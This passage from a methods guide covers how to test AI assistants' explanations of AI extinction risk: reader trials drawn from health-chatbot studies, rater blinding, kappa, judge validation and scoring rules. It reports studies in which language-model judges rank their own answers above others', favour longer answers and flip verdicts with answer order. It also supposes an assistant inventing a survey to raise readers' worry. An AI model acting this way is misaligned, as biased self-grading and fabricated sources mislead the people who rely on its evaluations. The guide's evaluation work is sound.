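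People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

Some of the loss occurred because the models didn't get the facts they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

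The success rate fell at least as much after the model had named a relevant condition as it did before. With GPT-4o, it fell by 29 percentage points from the model working alone to the conversation, and by more than 31 points from the conversation to the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions finally named in the answers, 39% were on the list, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions.

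Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they had trouble with different scenarios than real people did. Testers therefore can't replace human readers with simulated ones.

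The first kind of loss should matter less for AI risk, because a reader has no symptoms to leave out. It will still happen sometimes, since someone who asks only "Did Hinton really say 20%?" may get an answer about just that. The second kind seems likely to occur here too, because an answer that lists five expert positions resembles a chatbot's list of possible conditions, and a reader may remember only one.

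### Do newer assistants do better?

The three models are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues say that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but might not do better with real users. A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), suggests that assistants can partly remedy this by asking users for more information. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most public chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. In a smaller blinded study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people also rated an assistant that asked about their situation as more helpful and relevant.

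Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in Bean's trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. That explains the first loss but not the second, which was at least as large. Their own study can't show whether interviewing users reduces the second loss, because it scored the assistant's list of diagnoses and not what users understood. There is good evidence that an assistant can get more information from people by asking questions, but hardly any yet that this helps them understand more of what it tells them.

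Expertise only partly protects readers from false reliance on AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study of doctors, found both effects named in its title.

### Why readers' ratings are a poor guide

Asking readers whether an answer helped would be much easier than testing what they took away, but the question can't separate good assistants from bad ones if almost everyone says yes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

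Comparisons have a similar problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' scores clearly separated the models, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. Ten lay raters are very few, but Łajewska and Balog (2026) found a similar pattern in *Trust Me on This*. When they showed people two answers to a question, one objectively better, many trusted the worse one if it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

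In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

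Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In that selection, people judged the model's answers more accurately. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered correctly 67% of the time when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. Inconsistencies in its explanations lowered their confidence but not their error rate.

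### Do readers open the sources?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. The links were still associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suspect that the names of good sources were the reason. That is worrying if an assistant attaches a good name to a claim that the source doesn't support, because a citation protects readers from that error only if somebody checks it.

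In one experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The evidence was one click away on the same page, and participants named it as the most useful information they had. They used the evidence less when the system also gave an explanation in words. Participants knew their task was to judge the system, so ordinary readers probably look at evidence less often than they did.

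Giving readers easier access to the evidence may not be enough either. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked an AI's answers using the full document, selected passages, or a language model's help. The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the group with the model's help placed more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

Records of everyday use suggest that most users don't check what chatbots tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that 12 of 63 people who used chatbots for health information had checked it elsewhere, while 30 had followed the advice. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Software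 detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Roughly a third of the detected appeals may be errors, and the saved records may have lost some links. Even so, many users apparently read answers that appeal to experts without linking to a source. The records don't include clicks, so a reader trial should log them.

### A trial for AI risk

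A trial can randomly assign participants to three groups. One group uses the assistant, another reads a human-written page, and the third reads something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the assistant is any better than the obvious alternative, while the third shows what people already know or can guess. All participants get ten minutes, and the first two groups both try to find out how likely experts think extinction from AI is and why they disagree.

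If the assistant is Stampy, AISafety.info's own page on extinction is unsuitable because both groups might read the same text. A page that people from opposing camps write together would be better. Its writers shouldn't see the test, or they will write a page that answers it.

People from both camps write the test questions from the position table before anyone sees an answer. The table gives examples.

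| Test question | Correct answer | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| "Who gave lower estimates in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters or AI experts?" | Superforecasters | Mixing up who holds which view |
| "The surveyed researchers' 5% was the probability of what?" | Extinction or an equally lasting loss of human power | Forgetting what a figure measures |
| "Why do some researchers refuse to give a probability?" | They think that people are guessing and that the questions shape the guesses | Taking every critic for someone with a low estimate |
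| "Which of these discoveries would most weaken the argument that a capable AI would resist being switched off?" | The option that both camps chose in advance | Remembering a conclusion without its reasons |
| "Of 100 surveyed researchers, how many gave under 10%, from 10% to under 70%, and 70% or more?" | About 53, 42 and 5 | Believing in a consensus that doesn't exist |

The last question needs its own score. If *g* is the reader's number for each band and *t* the true one, then

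misplaced researchers = ½ Σ|*g* − *t*|.

A reader who believes that nearly everyone dismisses the risk might answer 90, 9 and 1. These differ from the correct figures by 37, 33 and 4, so this reader has misplaced 37 researchers out of 100. Another reader, who believes that most researchers are alarmed, might answer 16, 75 and 9 and also misplace 37. Their answers average to the correct figures of 53, 42 and 5. The tester therefore has to score each reader before averaging, because averaging the answers first would hide both errors.

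The tester can use saved conversations to locate a failure, as Bean and colleagues did. If the assistant never mentioned the superforecasters, the operator has to improve the answer's content. If it mentioned them in the ninth paragraph and readers missed it, the answer probably needs to be shorter. The tester could also give a small extra group the sample answer with its links and count how many notice that the survey doesn't support statement 2. The tester must correct the errors for them afterwards.

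A retest about four weeks later shows what readers still remember. They may remember a figure more easily than whose estimate it was or how it was defined, so they could remember a careful answer as "AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone". Answering a question helps people remember the answer, so half of the retest questions should be ones that were not in the first test.

If scores on a 20-question test have a standard deviation of 4 points, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two groups needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 251 people per group. If 30% don't return for the retest, the tester must recruit 359 per group, or 1,077 across three groups. At the £2.25 that Bean and colleagues paid each participant, the first session would cost about £2,400. The tester should also compare dropout between the groups, because if the weakest readers leave out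 of boredom or fear, the assistant will appear to teach better than it does.

*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, Alon's 2026 review of 27 studies, suggests that safe use may depend on people's ability to interpret and check answers as well as on the model. Testers should record each participant's education and earlier reading about AI, because a trial that recruits only members of AI forums could make a confusing assistant look clear.

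### Understanding or worry?

A group that wants people to take AI risk seriously may prefer to measure how worried readers are afterwards, while a company may hope to find them reassured. These invented results show what a measure of worry or reassurance would miss.

| | Assistant | Human-written page | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Researchers misplaced out of 100 | 38 | 22 | 40 |
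| Average change in readers' own estimate of the risk | +12 points | +1 point | 0 |

If the measure is how worried readers become, the assistant is the best tool for the campaign group, even though its readers learned almost nothing. An assistant could produce the same 12-point change in worry by making up a survey. Nobody knows how worried readers should be, so a tester who sets a target level of worry has assumed an answer to the question in dispute.

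A good explanation should sometimes change what a reader believes. Someone who thinks that no serious researcher expects a catastrophe ought to reconsider on learning that 47% of those surveyed put the risk at 10% or more, and so should someone who thinks that all experts expect extinction. The test already rewards such changes, because what researchers answered is a matter of fact and readers score better as their beliefs get closer to it. A reader's own estimate of the risk is different, because two people can understand the whole position table and still settle on 1% and 30%.

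Advocates may still object that, if the danger is real, people who can recite every position but carry on as before have missed what matters. Sceptics can say the same about people who understand the doubts but stay terrified. The objection does show that testing only whether readers know who said what would be too shallow, so the question about switching off an AI requires them to use an argument.

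The trial should still record readers' own estimates of the risk and their distress, before and after the explanation. A rise in distress without any gain in understanding is a harm the operator needs to know about. Changes in the estimates are harder to interpret. If readers who began at 0% move up and those who began at 90% move down, the assistant may have informed both groups, but people who give an extreme answer once also tend to give a milder one the next time. The group that read the unrelated text shows how much the estimates would have changed without any explanation.

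## Checking the raters and reaching a verdict

A rater who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who thinks the idea is silly can give the same answer different marks for balance. The position table limits this, but several questions on the rating form still call for judgement. A tester has to find out how much the scores depend on the rater before combining them into a verdict.

### Choosing the raters

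The tester should ask all raters for their own estimate of extinction risk, their employer and any public position on AI before they see an answer, because reading fifty answers may change their views. The tester can then recruit from both camps and people in between. Otero, who founded Ad Fontes Media, the company behind a well-known chart of bias in American news, took a similar step. According to the company's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, Otero rated the first outlets alone and later trained teams of politically diverse analysts, partly to offset any personal bias.

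Forum AI, a start-up that tests chatbots on news and politics, explains how it chooses raters in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. Experts must be able to present opposing arguments fairly, but they don't have to be neutral. A tester can check this ability by asking each candidate to write a paragraph defending the view they reject, then asking people who hold that view whether they recognise it as their own.

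Forum AI also uses only experts with public reputations, because they have more to lose by giving in to pressure. That rule could backfire when the topic is AI risk, because many of the most prominent experts are known for their position on it. Someone who has warned of extinction for ten years may find it awkward to praise a sceptical answer.

Raters shouldn't know which assistant wrote an answer, but hiding the name may not be enough. Guirgus, Giammanco and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Patient Education*, hid the names of four chatbots from five surgeons but still suspected that Perplexity's distinctive citations revealed which answers were its own. Since the raters have to judge the citations, putting them all in one format is better than deleting them. The tester can also ask the raters at the end to guess which assistant wrote each answer. With four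 assistants, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If the raters are right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed and the tester should report that.

The tester should also report the scores by camp. In this invented example, the scores are for balance, out of 5.

| | Worried raters | Sceptical raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Assistant B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

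A and B have the same average score, but the sceptics rated A much lower than the worried raters did. They gave B almost the same score as the worried raters did, so they aren't simply harsh markers. A teacher whose pupils hold mixed views would do better with B.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers treats expert disagreement fairly. Both pass 70 answers, both fail 10, and they split on the other 20, with each rater passing 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80%, which sounds good. But each rater passes 80 answers, so even if they had handed out their verdicts at random, both would have passed 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have failed 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

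κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

If the two raters had passed the same 40 answers and failed another 40 in common, they would still have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Kappa is lower in the original case because most answers passed, and two people who pass nearly everything will often agree without reading closely. A test report should give both the raw agreement and kappa.

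*Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT* uses common labels for kappa: 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial". These labels suggest more precision than 100 answers can give. The margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the underlying kappa could be anywhere from 0.13 ("slight") to 0.62 ("substantial"). Kappa among DISCERN's own testers ranged from 0.23 to 0.53.

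When two raters score an answer from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when the scores are close, so it suits the rating form better.

### When agreement is low

Low agreement can come from a vague form, untrained raters or a real dispute. To tell these apart, the tester needs to compare agreement within camps with agreement between them, which requires at least two raters in each camp.

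| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the same camp disagree, and their notes cite the same sentence but different score levels | Vague form | Rewrite the level and try it on new answers |
| Agreement is poor at first and improves with practice | Untrained raters | Train them on practice answers, then have them score the early answers again |
| Kappa is about 0.7 within each camp and 0.3 between camps | Real dispute | Keep both sets of scores and report them separately |

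Forum AI works through the first two problems before it automates anything. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company watches experts apply its criteria, rewrites the criteria where the experts diverge, and measures agreement again until it is strong. On AI risk, this process could go too far, because a tester could reach near-perfect agreement by deleting every question on which the camps differ, leaving only questions about details such as dates and links. A safer rule is to rewrite a question only if the raters, after comparing notes, agree that they had understood the wording differently.

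High agreement between raters doesn't prove that their scores are right. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025) had three surgeons rate four chatbots' answers about cancer operations. The surgeons agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.95), yet three of the chatbots averaged 0.0 for naming sources on a scale that starts at 1. The raters apparently all departed from the scale in the same way.

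### Language models as judges

Rating hundreds of answers takes people a long time, so many testers have a language model do it. In a 2026 study, Blackman and colleagues had three ChatGPT models use DISCERN to score archived copies of 42 web pages that people had already scored. The models' scores agreed only weakly to moderately with the human ones. The models overrated bad pages and underrated good ones. When they scored nine of the pages ten times each, a page's highest and lowest totals differed by 17.5 points on average and by as much as 43. Averaging the runs didn't bring the scores closer to the human ones. Giving the models DISCERN's guidance and asking about one item at a time helped a little.

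ChatGPT did no better at rating 75 web pages about diabetes. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* reports correlations of about 0.9 between the three human raters, but only 0.20 between their average and ChatGPT's scores. ChatGPT's mean score was 58.5, and the human raters' was 42.6. Subtracting 16 points from each of ChatGPT's scores would correct the mean but leave the pages in the wrong order.

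Models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without names. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge.

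If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is 2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference was 2.94. Showing the names lowered the average by only 0.09, so the models were probably responding to style more than to labels. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, so a tester who looked only at its scores would have missed its self-preference.

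An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places better, even after Ansari and colleagues controlled for which model wrote it. Longer answers may contain more of what a doctor needs, and the researchers had not finished the physician review that could show whether the rankings were right. But a judge that favors length would probably prefer a padded explanation of AI risk to a short one that readers would remember better.

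A judge can also favour answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family, even though no model judged its own output. The study used older open models. The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers swapped the two answers in a pair, the judge picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A tester who uses such comparisons should run each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the winner changes.

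These findings don't necessarily undermine *Corporate Loyalty*, whose judges were also language models. Finke and Casper argue that a biased judge would have had to guess from the text which company's model wrote it. Ansari and colleagues show that a judge can favour its own model's text without being told whose it is. But such a judge would favour that text whichever company the news story was about, and the partiality calculation subtracts any advantage that doesn't depend on the company in the story.

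### A judge with a stake in the dispute

Using judges from several companies reduces self-preference, but it doesn't make the panel independent on AI risk. Most of the models Kauk questioned gave answers near 10% and named loss of control as the main danger, so a panel of them might well find statements 5 and 6 of the sample answer reasonable. The judges' makers also have a stake in the dispute, and a charity that instructs a judge to reward "taking the risk seriously" creates the same problem from the other side.

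Models are therefore safer to use for narrow tasks that people can check, such as finding the sentence in a source that supports a statement. Even on this kind of task, DeepTRACE's judge correlated with people at only 0.62. Human raters from both camps should judge balance and uncertainty unless a model has matched each camp's scores on the same kind of answer.

### Validating a judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a judge's pass rate with a human-rated subset. The tester needs two figures from the subset: the *sensitivity* *q*₁, which is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the *specificity* *q*₀, the share of bad answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share *p* of all answers, then

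corrected pass rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 66% of 1,000 answers. People rate another 200 answers, chosen at random, and pass 120 of them. The judge passes 90% of those 120 and fails 70% of the other 80. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%. Without the correction, the tester would have reported 66% with a margin of error of 3 points, a range that excludes the better estimate of 60%.

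The corrected figure has a margin of about 10 points, because the tester knows the judge's error rates only roughly. The 200 human ratings alone also give 60%, with a margin of 7 points. Using this judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, and the tester should drop it. A judge that correctly classified about 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones would reduce the margin to about 5 points and be worth using.

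Comparing two assistants requires a separate human-rated subset of answers for each. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, and that using one subset for both can then reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose the answers above came from assistant A. Assistant B is slightly worse, with a true pass rate of 55%, but writes more smoothly, so the judge passes 95% of its good answers and fails only 50% of its bad ones. The judge then passes about 75% of B's answers. Correcting that figure with A's error rates leaves it at about 75%, so B appears to beat A by 15 points.

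Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on which answers are good, or have a rule for settling differences. That assumption may not hold for AI risk, so the tester may have to validate the judge against each camp separately. If the judge agrees with only one camp, its scores reflect that camp's view of a good answer.

### Total, profile or minimum requirements

The simplest way to combine the results is to add up the scores, but whoever decides how much each question counts can then choose the winner. Suppose assistant A scores 4 on each of the adapted form's fifteen questions, for a total of 60 out of 75. Assistant B cites a survey that doesn't exist and gets a 1 for faithfulness, but scores 5 on six of the other questions and 4 on the remaining eight, so it wins with 63. Doubling the weight of faithfulness produces a tie at 64, and tripling it puts A ahead by 68 to 65.

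Similarly, Grok averaged 63.0 in Sidhu and colleagues' study, which counts as "excellent", despite scoring 0.0 for both naming and dating its sources. It also told patients about a "rectal feeding tube" after an operation on the gullet. If the surgeons had kept to the scale and given 1 instead of 0 on both source items, its total would have been 65.

The score ranges for DISCERN's verbal ratings aren't fixed either. In the methods section of Guirgus and colleagues' paper, "excellent" starts at 63, but the caption of a later table puts it at 70. Perplexity's average of 64.2 is therefore "excellent" by the first cutoff and "good" by the second. A total of 27 is "poor" in that paper's methods section but "very poor" in Whittaker and Sun's review. The number of raters may also affect the scores. In Whittaker and Sun's review, tests with three or more raters averaged 55.1 and those with fewer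 averaged 50.8, though the larger panels may have rated better chatbots.

A *profile* avoids this by reporting each result separately. A journalist can look first at citations and a teacher at balance. But a profile gives busy readers no overall verdict on whether to use the assistant, and the assistant's maker can advertise whichever result looks best.

With *minimum requirements*, the assistant has to reach a set level on a few measures, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Assistant B would fail because of its invented survey, however clear its aims were. It is hard to choose how many requirements to set and how strict to make them.

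### What an any-failure rule does

On 20 May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported Forum AI's finding that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time" when answering questions about elections. The 90% covers all three kinds of failure, but is easily misread as the share of answers that were false. The Star's reprint of the full story, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, says nearly 36% of answers had at least one factual error, which means about 54% failed only on bias or source selection.

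Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives separate figures for all 12,542 answers, which also covered subjects such as health and the economy. About 30% contained a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality, and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer failed in two ways, the last two rates and the 36% would add up to only 76%, not 90%. The 90% must therefore mean either that the election answers did worse than the rest on neutrality or sources, or that the source check also counts other citations, such as the commercial sites that appeared in over 45% of answers.

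The separate figures are more useful to someone choosing a chatbot. ChatGPT made factual errors in about 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. Yet Claude had the best average score for source quality, and ChatGPT cited state-controlled outlets in 51% of its answers on foreign policy.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model and reports that its judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If both the judges and the experts failed a quarter of the answers, chance agreement would be 62.5%, so 86% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63. That is decent, but Forum AI's business is evaluating AI, so outsiders should be able to check the grading. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

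An any-failure rule, which fails an answer if it fails any check, gets stricter as checks are added. If an assistant passes each check 90% of the time, independently of the others, it fails at least one of three checks in 27% of answers, at least one of ten in 65%, and at least one of 22 in 90%. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used a similar rule for news answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that they found a significant issue in 45% of answers, from overlapping problems with sourcing (31%), accuracy (20%) and context (14%). That figure can't be compared with a failure rate based on different checks.

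Another drawback of allowing no failures is that an assistant becomes less likely to pass as the test gets longer. An assistant that invents a source in 1% of its answers has an 82% chance of getting through 20 answers without inventing one, but only a 13% chance of getting through 200.

The best compromise is probably to report a full profile and set three or four minimum requirements, each stated as a maximum rate and fixed before the test. Suppose at most 5% of answers may contain an invented source, and the tester has 200 answers. If 3 contain one, the plausible range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 4%, so the assistant passes. With 20, the range is 7% to 15%, and it fails. With 8, the range is 2% to 8%, so the tester needs more answers before reaching a verdict.

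### The report on the sample answer

A one-page report should let someone else repeat the test and see how certain each result is. Margins of error are easy to forget. The published text of *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* still has the note "authors to insert from R output" where the margin of error for the raters' agreement should be.

The details of the assistant and the dates below are invented, like the sample answer itself.

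| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" |
| Assistant | Example assistant, version 1.0, public website, web search on |
| Answer collected | 1 December 2026, new conversation, one run |
| Raters | One, so agreement is unknown |
| Retest | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or its documents change |

The results come from the tests in the earlier sections. The ranges in the last column are for the assistant's answers in general.

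| Measure | This answer | 95% range for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy, strict | 2 of 4 (50%) | 15–85% |
| Citation accuracy, lenient | 3 of 4 (75%) | 30–95% |
| Unsupported statements, strict | 4 of 6 (67%) | 30–90% |
| Disputed statements without a hedge or attribution | 2 of 2 (100%) | 34–100% |
| Settled statements with a needless hedge | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0–56% |
| Needed documents cited | 2 of 5 (40%) | Needs more questions |
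| Position table | 3 of 10 points | Needs more questions |
| Form: uncertainty and probabilities | 2 and 2 out of 5 | Needs more answers and a second rater |
| Form: dates and routes to catastrophe | 1 and 1 out of 5 | Needs more answers and a second rater |
| Slant | Not tested | Needs paired questions |
| Readers' understanding | Not tested | Needs a trial |

The ranges use Wilson's method, which works better with small counts than the usual formula. They are still too narrow because statements in the same answer tend to share faults.

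Suppose the tester had set three minimum requirements for a single answer: it must not cite an invented source, present a disputed figure as the truth, or claim a consensus that its own source contradicts. The sample answer meets the first requirement, since all its sources exist. Statement 6 breaks the second, and statement 2 breaks the third. The verdict is that nobody should give this answer to readers as it stands.

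That verdict doesn't apply to the assistant. Its citation accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, so it could be very poor or fairly good, and the tester would need the full set of about 200 questions to find out which. In the meantime, the operator can correct statements 2 and 6, add disempowerment to statement 1, and find a source for statement 5 or delete it.

The retest date matters even for an assistant that passes, because both its behaviour and the evidence it is judged against can change. Kirgis and colleagues saw one model's behaviour reverse within two months, and a new survey of AI researchers could immediately make the position table out of date.
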